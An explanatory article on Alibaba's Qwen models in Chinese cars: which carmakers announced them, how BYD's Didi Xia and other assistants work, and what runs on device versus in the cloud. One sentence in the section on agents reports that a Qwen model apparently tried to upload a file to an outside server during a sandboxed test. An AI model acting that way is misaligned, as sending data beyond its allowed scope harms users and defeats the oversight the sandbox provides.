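# Alibaba's Qwen in cars from BYD, Volkswagen's Chinese joint venture and other carmakers

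## What are Qwen and an in-car assistant?

Qwen (Chinese: Qianwen, 千问) is the name of both a family of artificial intelligence models and a consumer assistant app from Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company. An in-car assistant is software that responds to speech and carries out requests, usually under the carmaker's own brand name. According to an announcement at the Beijing Auto Show on 24 April 2026, Qwen will be added to cars from BYD, Geely, Li Auto, SAIC Volkswagen (the joint venture of Volkswagen and the Chinese carmaker SAIC) and other makers in China. People will be able to order food or book a hotel by speaking to the car.

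The assistant is part of what the industry calls the smart cockpit, which is made up of the cabin's screens, microphones, cameras, chips and software. The smart cockpit does not include the systems that drive the car.

### Alibaba and its consumer services

Alibaba describes itself as a technology company focused on "AI + Cloud and consumption". The consumption half matters as much here as the AI. Software that buys dinner on a driver's behalf needs a shop, a courier, a map and a way to pay, and Alibaba has all of these within what it calls its ecosystem:

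- Amap provides maps and directions.
- Alipay handles payment.
- Taobao Instant Commerce delivers meals and other goods on demand.
- Fliggy sells travel, including hotel rooms.
- Damai sells tickets to concerts and other events.

Alibaba launched Taobao Instant Commerce inside its Taobao shopping app at the end of April 2025 and later gave the same name to Ele.me, its existing food delivery service.

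The Qwen app followed in November 2025, and Taobao Instant Commerce joined it on 15 January 2026. Alibaba had therefore already linked a Qwen assistant to food delivery three months before the Beijing Auto Show, and the car was a new place to use that link. By June 2026, Alibaba listed all five services among those it had connected to the app.

### Large language models and the Qwen family

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, producing an answer one token at a time. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by running the model over a very large amount of text and gradually adjusting them so that the token that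 actually came next becomes more probable. They then train the model to follow instructions, using sample answers and graded attempts.

A sentence can be probable and still be false. The model can't check whether a restaurant is open tonight by calculating probabilities alone, so it needs a connection to other software.

Alibaba trains Qwen models in many sizes and replaces them quickly. In the name Qwen2-7B, the 2 is the generation and 7B means seven billion parameters. "VL" marks a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and "Max" marks the top tier.

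Many Qwen models are open-weight, meaning Alibaba publishes their parameters and others can download them, adapt them and run them on their own machines. A carmaker could therefore run a Qwen model on a chip in the car or in its own data centre, without sending each request to Alibaba. It could also pay Alibaba to run the model. Either arrangement could be called "built on Qwen", so a buyer learns little from the phrase alone about who handles the requests.

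*Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, calls Qwen the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models and links to an August 2026 Bloomberg story that put the total at three billion downloads. Downloads are a poor count of users, since one developer may download the same files many times, but they do show that building on Qwen has become common.

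Alibaba has been less open with its largest models. It called all the Qwen3 models open source when it launched the series in April 2025 (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*), but it kept the later Qwen3-Max closed. Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, was the first Max-tier model with downloadable weights, though the downloadable version handled only text, while the full model also accepted images (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, 2026).

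Three months later, on 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and promised smaller open versions, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Qwen3.8-Max did have open weights, but the Max models before it did not. By 4 December Alibaba had released a smaller version, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local use, under a licence that permits modification and commercial use.

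Alibaba's own charts, as Stan relays them, put its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, DeepSWE v1.1 (75.7 against 74.2), and well behind it on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (48.5 against 59.6). These scores place Qwen near the front of the field but not in the lead. They are weak evidence of how well a model would work in a car, because coding tests do not measure whether it can pick out a restaurant's name over road noise. The Beijing announcement also came more than six months before Qwen4, so we can't judge the model in the first of these cars by Qwen4-Max.

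### How command-based assistants work

Drivers could speak to their cars long before language models existed. In the older design, the driver presses a button or says a wake phrase, and speech recognition software turns the sound into text. A second program compares that text with a fixed list of commands. Each command is a template with blanks and corresponds to one action in the car. If the text fits a template, the program fills in the blanks and runs the action. Otherwise, the driver hears an error message.

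A template might be "set the temperature to [number] degrees". When a driver says "Set the temperature to 22 degrees", the program matches the sentence to the template, puts 22 in the blank and passes it to the climate control. Engineers can add other wordings, such as "make it 22 degrees". Many later systems replaced literal matching with a statistical classifier that tolerates loose phrasing, but the classifier still has to choose from a fixed list of intents, each of which is one thing the speaker wants done.

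Now suppose the driver says, "I'm freezing, and we should pick up something hot to eat before we get to my sister's." This sentence holds two intents and matches no template, because it contains no number and doesn't mention a temperature setting. The restaurant has to be on the way to an address the driver hasn't given, and "hot" could mean warm or spicy. A crude keyword matcher might turn up the heating, but only because it caught the word "hot", and it would miss the request for food.

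A language model can turn the same sentence into two structured instructions, one to raise the cabin temperature and one to search for food along the route, even if no engineer anticipated the wording. It can also respond with a question about what the driver meant by "hot".

The old design still has advantages. The same recognised text always triggers the same action, engineers can test every command on the list, and the system runs on a modest chip with no network. It is arguably the better tool for opening a window. A language model may respond differently to two phrasings of the same request, or produce an instruction that looks right but is wrong. A carmaker can use both, keeping fixed commands for the car's own functions and sending everything else to a model.

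### Multimodal models, agents, and where the computing happens

A multimodal model accepts several kinds of input, such as speech, images and text. Ding describes an early example from Alibaba, a Qwen2.5 model from spring 2025 that could process text, pictures, audio and video and was small enough to run on phones and laptops. In a car, such a model could use the microphone and a camera together, so a passenger might ask about a building outside the window.

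A multimodal model does not necessarily accept sound. Stan lists text, images and video as the inputs for Qwen4-Max, and TechNode lists the same three for Qwen4-35B-A3B. A car that used either model would still need separate speech recognition to turn speech into text, which can introduce errors. Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models are the branch that accepts audio directly.

An agent is an AI system that plans steps and uses other software to complete a task, whereas a chatbot only answers. Suppose a driver asks for a coffee to collect on the way to work. The model receives the driver's request and descriptions of the software it may use, such as a map search and an ordering service. It writes a structured request to the map search, and an ordinary program runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. The model then writes the next request and continues this way until the order is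 ready for the driver to confirm.

An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answers because an agent can spend money or move data. Stan recounts an October 2026 incident in which the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. No car was involved, and a single test is thin evidence about the whole Qwen family, but this kind of behaviour matters once a model can act.

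On-device computing, which Alibaba calls "edge", runs the assistant's model on a chip in the car. Cloud computing runs it in a data centre that the car reaches over the mobile network. An on-device model keeps working without a mobile signal, such as in a tunnel, and can process sound from the cabin without sending it out of the car. A data centre can run far larger models.

Simple arithmetic shows how much larger. If each parameter takes up half a byte, which is a common level of compression, then:

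- Qwen2-7B, with 7 billion parameters, needs about 3.5 gigabytes of memory.
- Qwen4-35B-A3B, with 35 billion, needs about 17.5 gigabytes.
- Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion, needs about 1,200 gigabytes.

The first is plausible in a car, but the last is not. Both Qwen4 models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model runs at a time. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, about 3 billion of the 35 billion parameters are active, hence the "A3B" in its name. This saves computation but not much memory, because the program may need any of the other parameters for the next token and has to keep them available.

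Cloud models also cost money each time they are used. Stan gives the developer price of Qwen4-Max as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. At those rates, an exchange with 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens would cost about 0.4 US cents. An agent may need several such exchanges to place one food order, which is still cheap compared with the meal. The cost matters more across millions of cars, where drivers mostly make simple requests such as opening a window.

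### Alibaba's car projects up to 2024

Alibaba's route into cars began with Banma, also called Zebra, a smart cockpit software company it set up with SAIC on 22 November 2015. SAIC's Roewe RX5 used Banma's operating system the following year, according to the chapter *History, Development and Corporate Structure* (2026) in Banma's draft listing document of March 2026. The same chapter dates Banma's work with SAIC Volkswagen to 2020, so the Volkswagen venture in the Beijing announcement had already been a Banma partner for about six years. Banma also calls itself the largest software-focused supplier of smart cockpits in China by 2024 revenue, based on a market study it commissioned.

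Banma is no longer a subsidiary of Alibaba, though news reports often treat it as simply Alibaba's. It became a subsidiary in November 2020, when two Alibaba subsidiaries handed over a company in connection with the operating system's intellectual property. They received new Banma shares in return, which gave Alibaba more than half of the votes. In December 2024 the two owners agreed to leave the votes on some of Alibaba's shares unused. This reduced Alibaba's share of the votes to about 48 per cent, and Banma ceased to be a subsidiary on 27 December.

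By March 2026, after further share issues and transfers, Alibaba held 41.67 per cent of the shares and 37.09 per cent of the votes, while SAIC held 32.90 per cent of the shares and 35.48 per cent of the votes. Neither has a majority of the votes, and the document's *Definitions* chapter (2026) names both as controlling shareholders.

The ownership split may change again. China Daily's *Alibaba-backed Banma Network plans Hong Kong listing* (2025) carried a Reuters report that Alibaba's stake in Banma, then 44.72 per cent, would fall to 30 per cent after the listing. Banma's first listing application lapsed, and it had filed a second by June 2026, according to *斑马智能IPO隐忧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

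Alibaba also tried to get into cars without owning the cockpit software. In January 2019 BMW announced that it would build Tmall Genie, Alibaba's cloud-based voice assistant for the home, into selected models in China by the end of that year. In its press release, *Premiere in China* (Horn, 2019), BMW promised that drivers could place online orders, look up cinema listings, play music and check the weather at their destination. The release is a statement of intent and doesn't prove what reached customers, but it shows that BMW was promoting the idea of shopping by voice from the driver's seat seven years before the Beijing show. BMW described the idea in much the same terms, as a way for customers to continue their digital lives in the car.

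Qwen became involved in September 2024, when Alibaba Cloud and the American chipmaker Nvidia presented a plan at Alibaba's Apsara Conference. The plan, developed with Banma, was to put Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL on Nvidia's Drive AGX Orin, a computer that many Chinese electric cars use for automated driving. AutoTechInsight's *Alibaba, Nvidia collaborate on advanced autonomous driving solution* describes a voice assistant that can hold a conversation over several turns and make suggestions unprompted. These are cockpit functions, although the article classifies the plan as autonomous driving. Alibaba Cloud and Nvidia also planned to work on Orin's successor, Drive Thor.

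AutoTechInsight names Li Auto, Great Wall Motors, Zeekr and Xiaomi as makers whose cars use Nvidia's Orin computer, but a car with Orin does not necessarily have a Qwen assistant.

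## What was announced in April 2026, and which cars have it?

Alibaba Cloud (2026), the group's cloud computing business, which sells access to the Qwen models, named nine "leading Chinese automakers" that announced the "integration" of Qwen on the opening day of the Beijing show:

- BYD, the largest Chinese maker of electric and plug-in hybrid cars
- Geely, whose brands include the premium electric brand Zeekr
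- Li Auto, a younger company known for large family SUVs
- Changan, Dongfeng and BAIC, three state-owned carmakers
- Great Wall, which mostly makes SUVs and pickup trucks
- SAIC Volkswagen
- IM Motors, an electric car brand of SAIC

SAIC therefore has a stake in two of the nine.

Alibaba promised in a single sentence that "select models" from these nine companies would "in the near future" let people book hotels, buy tickets for tourist attractions, order food delivery, track parcels "and more" from inside the cabin. It named no models and gave no dates. It also didn't say whether existing owners would get the services through an over-the-air update (new software sent to the car over the mobile network) or would have to buy a new car.

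Further down, Alibaba switched to the present tense and wrote that users "can complete a wide range of operations directly from their vehicles", including ordering food and paying. But the only existing car it mentioned was a Hongqi, from a company outside the nine, and it had earlier left food delivery to later versions of that car's system. A reader could easily think that cars on sale can already do all of this. Alibaba also said that it was adapting a Qwen model to Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor computer, but Morocco World News (2026), citing Al Arabiya, went further and reported that the system would run on Nvidia's chips.

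A carmaker could also say that it had "integrated" Qwen if it had only connected its cars to the model over the internet. Internet Info Agency (2026), in a survey of the Beijing show, reported that some Chinese carmakers had earlier announced collaborations with the AI company DeepSeek. Most of these only connected the car to DeepSeek's model in this way, and the results were poor in use.

### How many carmakers, and which Volkswagen?

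Reports give different numbers of carmakers. DIGITIMES's *Smart cockpit's next test* (2026) cited a Chinese media figure of more than ten but named only four. That figure may come from adding Hongqi and BMW, which have separate Qwen deals, to the nine carmakers Alibaba listed. Internet Info Agency listed seven, leaving out both SAIC companies. Alibaba's list is the only one of these from a party to the deals, but it may be incomplete because Alibaba introduced it with "including".

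"Volkswagen" here means SAIC Volkswagen. Morocco World News called it a local joint venture with Volkswagen, and PYMNTS's *Alibaba Embeds Voice AI Into Chinese Vehicles* called it "a local offshoot". The difference matters to buyers in China because Volkswagen has another large joint venture there, with the state-owned carmaker FAW, that has chosen a competitor of Qwen.

That competitor is Doubao, the AI model of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In August 2026 ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, announced that FAW-Volkswagen's new electric ID. AURA T6 would use Doubao. It also said its work with FAW-Volkswagen already covered all of the venture's combustion-engine models, according to 热点聚焦's *一汽-大众ID. AURA T6接入豆包大模型* (2026). Two cars with a Volkswagen badge may therefore use AI models from different companies.

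According to CNBC, as cited by PYMNTS, it was unclear whether Alibaba planned to offer the features in cars sold outside China. Alibaba's announcement did not mention other countries.

### Hongqi: a planner that could not yet order

Earlier in 2026, FAW's premium brand Hongqi announced that its Lingxi cockpit system had integrated Qwen's agent features, starting with the HS6 PHEV, a plug-in hybrid SUV. Alibaba Cloud called this a first for the car industry in China.

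In this system, the driver's request goes to Qwen in the cloud. Qwen splits it into parts and searches for suitable places and routes using live map data from Amap, and the car's screen displays the suggestions. Alibaba's sample request combines a destination, a lunch stop and a deadline for reaching the airport, which Qwen turns into one itinerary that accounts for weather and traffic.

This is a real advance on a fixed list of commands, if it works as Alibaba described. But it gives the driver only a plan and a route, and the driver still has to arrange lunch. The first Qwen car lacked the services at the centre of the Beijing announcement. Alibaba said that "future iterations" would gradually add Taobao Instant Commerce for deliveries, Damai for event tickets and Fliggy for travel, but it gave no dates for these either.

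Alibaba nevertheless described the Hongqi system as a move from managing the cabin to carrying out "real-world tasks". That description is fair if choosing a restaurant and navigating to it counts as a task, but it doesn't show whether the system can place orders or make payments.

However, Internet Info Agency included the HS6 PHEV in a list of new cars that use Doubao. The article is a rough machine translation that turns Doubao into "D-Bag" and dates the 2026 show to 2024, so it is weak evidence on its own. It may still be right, because one car can use several models, for example one for planning trips and another for conversation, and BYD lists both Qwen and Doubao for its assistant.

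### BMW: a separate deal without shopping

BMW also presented a Qwen assistant at the Beijing show, under an agreement separate from the announcement about the nine carmakers. It is the new Chinese version of the BMW Intelligent Personal Assistant, and it combines Qwen with Yan AI, Banma's software for connecting a model to the car. As Alibaba Cloud's *BMW Group China and Alibaba Redefine the AI Voice Interaction* (2026) describes it, the assistant has three agents:

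- Travel Companion plans trips and finds places that meet several conditions, such as a well-rated shopping mall with parking.
- Car Genius answers questions about the car, including what a warning light means, using a BMW database of more than 200,000 service entries.
- General Knowledge covers everything from the weather and financial markets to science.

As Alibaba describes them, none of the three orders food or books a room. This is a little surprising, because the Tmall Genie plan that Horn announced for BMW in 2019 included shopping. Neither company announced a purchasing feature, but BMW may add one later, since both spoke of deepening their work together.

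The BMW deal is more specific than the one for the nine carmakers in other respects. Alibaba named the long-wheelbase iX3 as the first car and said the new 7 Series would follow. The iX3 belongs to the Neue Klasse, BMW's new generation of electric cars. Alibaba also said that BMW uses Qwen through Model Studio, the service through which Alibaba Cloud runs models for paying customers. So "built on Qwen" here means that Alibaba, not BMW, operates the model. Alibaba did not say when either car would reach customers.

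### BYD's Didi Xia

BYD is the only one of the nine companies with a documented rollout. The Qwen name is easy to miss because BYD calls its in-car assistant Didi Xia (迪迪虾), roughly "Didi Shrimp". "Di" is the last character of BYD's Chinese name, 比亚迪. The assistant is unrelated to the ride-hailing company Didi, which writes its name with different characters. BYD calls Didi Xia the car industry's first "AI super agent", but Hongqi's Qwen system came earlier, so the claim depends on what counts as a super agent.

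#### Which car was first?

Reports differ on when Didi Xia first reached customers. *首款搭载“迪迪虾”车型！比亚迪宋Ultra DM-i开启交付* (2026), published by the technology site 快科技 on 8 June 2026, reported that BYD had delivered the first Song Ultra DM-i cars in Zhengzhou. The car is a plug-in hybrid SUV that starts at 129,900 yuan. The headline called it the first car with Didi Xia, but the article called it the first with Didi Xia in BYD's Dynasty series, which includes the Song, Tang and Han.

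Three months later, IT之家's *比亚迪腾势N8L纯电全球首搭“迪迪虾”AI超级智能体* (2026) named a different car as the first in the world, the electric N8L from BYD's premium brand Denza, due to go on sale on 14 September. Neither outlet explained the discrepancy.

BYD may have released an early version in June and treated the fuller September version as the real launch. The functions in 快科技's June report fit this explanation. The assistant could break a long spoken request into several navigation steps, recognise people by their voices and understand Cantonese, Sichuanese and a mixture of Chinese and English. It could also cool a stuffy cabin, switch to a quiet mode when a child fell asleep in the back, and warn a driver who had left a phone on the passenger seat. The report did not mention Qwen or any way to order a meal or book a hotel.

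In a September report, IT之家 listed companies that had congratulated Denza on the launch of the N8L, including Alibaba Cloud, Taobao Instant Commerce, Amap and Alipay, but also Volcano Engine and Doubao. A congratulatory poster is marketing and doesn't establish what software is in the car.

IT之家's *比亚迪第二代腾势D9车型OTA升级，AI超级智能体“迪迪虾”上新* (2026) is better evidence. It reported on 19 September that the second-generation Denza D9 had recently received Didi Xia by over-the-air update. It also listed sixteen partners whose models or agents Didi Xia had connected to. Two are general AI models, Qwen and Doubao, and the others range from music and video services to COLMO, a home appliance brand.

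#### What a driver can order

Didi Xia relies on service agents, which outside companies run and the in-car assistant can call on. *比亚迪发布AI智能体「迪迪虾」，多款车型将陆续推送* (杨, 2026) gave the most detailed list on 20 October. Taobao Instant Commerce provides the agent for food delivery, Fliggy the one for hotels, Amap the one for navigation and Alipay one for everyday services. Other companies can connect their own agents through a BYD platform that supports common technical standards.

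These agents cover part of what Alibaba had promised in April. BYD lists food delivery and hotel booking but not parcel tracking or tickets for tourist attractions, although Fliggy or Alipay could offer those without BYD listing them separately.

杨's article reads much like BYD's marketing. It describes almost every agent as an industry first and reports no test of whether an order went through. Its list is good evidence of what BYD says it has connected, but much weaker evidence that drivers can use these agents reliably.

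Qwen's role is less clear than that of Alibaba's shops and services. BYD handles quick tasks such as vehicle controls in the car and sends harder requests to the cloud, but none of these reports explains how it divides the work between Qwen and Doubao. When someone in a Denza asks for noodles, Qwen, Doubao or one of BYD's own models might interpret the request. If the order goes to the Taobao Instant Commerce agent, Alibaba gets the business whichever model interprets it. The statement that a BYD "has Qwen" is best read as meaning that Qwen is one of the models connected to the car's assistant.

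#### Which BYD cars have it

According to 杨, by 20 October BYD had sent Didi Xia to five named models "and others" built on Xuanji 2.0, BYD's electronic architecture, which joins the computers for the cabin, the driving systems and the electric powertrain. Several of the cars are "flash-charging" editions, BYD's term for versions that charge very fast. On 7 November the car blogger 驾仕派 reported in *迪迪虾OTA上车比亚迪大汉，AI智能体体验拓展更多车型* (2026) that the Da Han had also received Didi Xia.

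The table sets these cars beside the Hongqi and the BMWs.

| Car | Status | What Qwen does there | Ordering and booking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hongqi HS6 PHEV | Announced early in 2026 | Interprets requests and plans trips with Amap data | Left to later versions | Alibaba Cloud |
| BMW iX3 Long Wheel Base, then 7 Series | Announced April 2026, without a sale date | Powers three agents for trips, car questions and general knowledge | Not among the functions described | Alibaba Cloud |
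| BYD Song Ultra DM-i | First deliveries reported 8 June 2026 | Not stated | Not mentioned | 快科技 |
| Denza D9, second generation | Update reported 19 September 2026 | One of two general models listed; exact task not stated | Food delivery and travel partners connected | IT之家 |
| Denza Z9GT, N8L and N9 flash-charging editions; BYD Da Tang | Updated by 20 October 2026 | Not stated | Food delivery and hotel agents | 杨 |
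| BYD Da Han | Update reported 7 November 2026 | Not stated | Not mentioned | 驾仕派 |
| Denza Z9S, Fangcheng S, BYD Seal 08 | Update still to come on 20 October 2026 | Not stated | Planned with Didi Xia | 杨 |

The rollout was still going on in late November. Another car blogger, 买车问问, said in the video *比亚迪AI超级智能体迪迪虾实测* (2026) that cars on Xuanji 2.0 were receiving the update one after another.

BYD seems to have planned a faster rollout. 快科技 reported in June that BYD would send Didi Xia in batches during the third quarter to 26 models with the higher versions of its driver assistance system and to 25 models on DiLink 150, a version of its cockpit platform. The updates began that quarter, but 杨 and 驾仕派 name six cars in total. The counts are not directly comparable, because the two groups in the plan may overlap, the figures may count trim levels as separate models, and 杨's list was incomplete.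 Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that BYD was behind its June plan.

Many existing owners will not get the upgrade. 快科技 reported that cars with the older DiLink 50 and DiLink 100 platforms could not receive it, because the more advanced AI functions put a continuous load on the chip. Whether a BYD can have Didi Xia therefore depends on its cockpit hardware as well as its model.

Basic controls such as opening windows and changing the volume are to remain free, but BYD planned to charge a subscription for advanced functions. 快科技's examples of these were accurate meeting notes and emotionally responsive conversation. As of June, BYD had not announced prices, and the examples don't show whether ordering dinner would count as basic or advanced.

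### SAIC Volkswagen: plans with several suppliers

As of early December 2026, there were no known reports that any of the other eight carmakers had shipped a Qwen feature. Some may have done so anyway, because carmakers usually sell the assistant under their own brand and could start using Qwen in a routine update without telling customers. For several of the eight, enough is known about their new assistants to see what Qwen's role might be.

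Alibaba named SAIC Volkswagen as a Qwen partner, but one of the carmaker's new cars at the same show, the ID. ERA 9X, used a competing model, Doubao, according to Internet Info Agency. The report is again poorly translated, so this detail may be inaccurate.

Volkswagen also has a group plan for AI agents in China that goes beyond the SAIC venture. 盖世汽车's *大众全域AI智能体 预计下半年上车* (2026) reported that Ralf Brandstätter, who heads Volkswagen Group China, discussed a roadmap called "Agentic AI for All" on 27 May. From the second half of 2026, Volkswagen would put AI agents into all new models based on CEA, the electronic architecture it uses for new cars in China.

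In June, 网通社's *大众汽车下半年为中国市场车型引入本地化AI语音助手,整合技术* (2026) reported that Volkswagen's new voice assistant for China would combine technology from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. (It gives the launch as the second half of 2024, evidently a misprint for 2026.) The report does not name Qwen. Alibaba's technology could be a Qwen model, but it could equally be maps, payment or cloud services.

The design also differs from the one Alibaba presented in April, which runs partly in the car and partly in the cloud. 网通社 reported that the Volkswagen assistant would do all its computing in the car. Such an assistant would still need a connection to order from a restaurant, but 网通社 did not mention ordering. Volkswagen may be preparing two systems, or the short report may have simplified one.

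At an industry meeting in June, SAIC Volkswagen's general manager, Tao Hailong, said that AI assistants in cars should move from following commands to understanding what people intend, and he warned against adding AI for its own sake (王 and 凌, 2026, *AI上车，让汽车学会“察言观色”*, for the state news agency Xinhua). In the reported remarks, he did not mention a Qwen car or a launch date.

### Geely and Li Auto: new assistants, no established Qwen role

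Geely and Li Auto both showed ambitious assistants in spring 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean their cars were the promised Qwen cars.

Geely's "Super Agent" made its debut in the Zeekr 8X. Internet Info Agency named StepFun, a Chinese AI company that trains its own large models, and the technology company Qianli as partners in its development, but not Alibaba. The same article listed Geely among the carmakers that had announced Qwen integration, so Geely apparently had at least two AI projects under way. Qwen seems unlikely to be the main model in the Zeekr 8X, though Geely could still use it for individual services.

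The supplier of the AI model in Li Auto's L9 Livis, a large SUV launched in May, is unknown. 王 and 凌 reported that Li Auto runs a multimodal model on a Qualcomm chip in the car. The driver can make several requests in one sentence, such as to close the windows, play music and give directions, and the assistant works out the separate actions. It also offers "life services", a broad Chinese term that can cover food and bookings. These functions are close to what Alibaba had promised a few weeks earlier, but the similarity isn't evidence that Alibaba supplied the model.

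As with the Zeekr 8X, there is a small reason to doubt that Qwen is the main model in the L9 Livis. Internet Info Agency discussed both cars as examples of carmakers developing agents with their own research staff. Such a carmaker can still start from another company's open-weight model. Without a statement from Li Auto or Alibaba, Qwen's role in the L9 Livis is unclear.

### Dongfeng, BAIC, Changan, Great Wall and IM Motors

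There is less information about the remaining five carmakers. At the Beijing show, Dongfeng also announced that it would define a new generation of "AI cars" with Alibaba's competitor Volcano Engine, Internet Info Agency reported. Dongfeng's place on Alibaba's list therefore doesn't show which AI model its future cars will mainly use.

BAIC showed new production cars in June. 王 and 凌 described three from its electric brand Arcfox, in which one computer handles both the cabin and driver assistance. They listed the cars' functions as automated parking, assisted driving on motorways and in cities, and support for several displays, but did not mention Qwen or voice ordering.

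The only public information about Qwen in cars from Changan, Great Wall and IM Motors is the April announcement and reports repeating it. No specific IM model with Qwen appears in those reports, although IM might seem a likely early adopter because its parent, SAIC, has worked with Alibaba on cockpit software for more than ten years.

Seven months is a short time in the car industry, so the absence of cars doesn't mean the deals have failed. Internet Info Agency put the expected development time for a car designed around AI from the start at 30 to 36 months, so a project begun in April 2026 would finish in late 2028 or 2029. BYD's updates show that an assistant can arrive much sooner when the car already has suitable hardware. It is unclear which of these routes the other carmakers meant by "the near future".

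### Tesla and Alipay, outside the April list

Tesla may become a Qwen customer, though it was not part of the Beijing announcement. On 31 July 2026, 财联社's *阿里千问已在特斯拉车机内测* (2026) carried a report from the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese business newspaper, that Qwen was in an advanced stage of testing in Tesla's Chinese cars. The newspaper cited several unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, who said that the plans covered conversation, car control, navigation and tasks for the driver, and that a launch was close. Neither Alibaba Cloud nor Tesla China had responded.

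新浪科技's *特斯拉中国车机内测千问，深度测试完成上车在即* (2026) published the same claims on the same day but credited them to another outlet, Jiemian News. The wording is nearly identical, down to the list of planned abilities, so the two reports probably come from the same people and do not confirm each other. By early December, no outlet had reported a launch.

Tesla started rolling out Doubao on 31 July. According to 新浪科技, software version 2026.14.13 brought it to the Model 3, Model Y, Model S and Model X in China, for owners with Tesla's paid entertainment package.

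Alipay also has an in-car agent, and presented version 3.0 of it on 27 November during the Guangzhou auto show, 欧阳 (2026) reported in *座舱服务进入AI原生Agent时代 车内一句话就可以购票点奶茶*. People in the car can order food, buy tickets and pay for fuel, charging and parking by speaking to it, and it can make suggestions based on the driver's preferences and location. 欧阳 did not connect the product with Qwen or with a particular car model.

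This makes it harder to count Qwen cars by what drivers can order from them. A car could have voice ordering through Alipay or Taobao Instant Commerce while a different company's model runs its main assistant. Qwen can also run a car's agents without any of them selling anything, as in the BMW deal.

### The Desay SV agreement

In the most recent deal, Desay SV, which supplies electronics to the carmakers, signed a framework agreement with Alibaba Cloud on 24 November, according to EconoTimes' *Desay SV, Alibaba Cloud Plan Edge-Cloud AI for Smart Cabins* (2026). Smart-cockpit products brought in 9.756 billion of Desay SV's 14.901 billion yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about two thirds.

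The agreement gives Desay SV priority access to Qwen models for testing and use. Desay SV also plans to develop cabin agents with Alibaba's Tongyi Laboratory, combining Qwen with Alibaba's consumer applications. It listed possible uses including interaction through speech and other inputs, managing the car's energy use, predicting faults and "motion control". Motion control would take Qwen beyond the cockpit and towards the systems that move the car, but Desay SV did not say that any of these functions was in commercial use.

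The two companies did not name a carmaker or car model, or give an investment sum or production date. This is even less specific than the April announcement, which named the companies whose cars would get the services.

If the supplier Desay SV builds Qwen into a cockpit computer that it sells to several carmakers, each of them could offer the model without developing the connection itself. Desay SV said in its half-year report that its fifth-generation cockpit platform had entered mass production at Li Auto, but neither company has said that the Qwen work will go into that platform.

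## What runs in the car, and what runs in the cloud?

Alibaba Cloud's "edge + cloud" design divides the work between two kinds of Qwen model. Qwen-Omni, which accepts sound directly, runs on a chip in the car. It interprets input from the microphones and cameras, and Alibaba promises that it will respond quickly even when the connection is weak or intermittent. Other Qwen models in Alibaba's data centres split a request into intents, plan the steps and call service agents to carry them out.

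The known Qwen cars do not clearly follow this plan. Hongqi and BMW use Qwen in the cloud, and the reports on BYD's Didi Xia do not name Qwen-Omni as the model that handles quick tasks in the car. The on-device part of the plan reached customers through Banma, which adapted Qwen-Omni into a package called AutoOmni. The first car with AutoOmni is the Freelander 8, whose maker is not among the nine on Alibaba's list.

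It is also unclear from Alibaba's description whether the car sends recorded speech to the cloud or transcribes it first and sends only text. Alibaba credits the cloud models with understanding spoken commands, but Qwen-Omni can do that too. Six seconds of uncompressed speech, at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, takes 192,000 bytes, while the same request written in twenty Chinese characters takes about 60. Compression reduces the difference, but text still gets through on weak connections where audio may stall.

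### What still works without a signal

A chip in the car can replace the cloud's computing but not the outside world's information. Alibaba has not listed which functions work offline, but what each request needs gives most of the answer:

| Request | What it needs | With no connection |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window | Speech recognition and a link to the car's controls | Works |
| Explain a warning light | The car's manual | Works if the carmaker stored the manual in the car |
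| Drive to a saved address | A map and a satellite position | Works with a stored map, but without live traffic |
| Find a restaurant that is open now | Current listings | Fails, or gives an outdated answer |
| Order a meal or book a room | Current prices and stock, payment, and acceptance by the seller | Fails |

The car could save the order and send it once the signal returns. By then the price may have changed or the kitchen may have closed, so the driver would have to confirm it again.

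Banma says on its product page *World's First On-Device Multimodal Large Model Solution for Production Vehicles* that 90 per cent of "perception–decision–execution scenarios" run entirely in the car. It does not define a scenario. If opening a window counts as one and ordering dinner as another, the figure could be correct even if every purchase needed the cloud. Banma also sells a separate system that runs in the cloud, so a car with Banma's software may have little AI on board.

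### How sound and images become tokens

Alibaba's Qwen Team set out the basic design in March 2025, in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). Before a language model can work with speech, other software has to turn the sound into something that fits beside text tokens:

1. The software converts the microphone signal to 16,000 samples a second.
2. It cuts the signal into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in 128 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a chart of which pitches were loud at which moment.
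3. A neural network called an audio encoder condenses the spectrogram into one list of numbers for every 40 milliseconds of sound.
4. These lists enter the language model in the same sequence as the text.

Each list of numbers is an audio token. Unlike a text token, which comes from a fixed vocabulary, an audio token can take any value, so it can carry a speaker's words along with the tone or hesitation that an ordinary transcript loses.

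The Qwen Team has since made each token cover more sound: 80 milliseconds in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and 160 milliseconds in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (April 2026). A six-second request shrank from 150 tokens to 75 and then to about 38. The saving matters most for an assistant that listens throughout a drive, because an hour of sound takes 90,000 tokens at the original rate and 22,500 at the latest.

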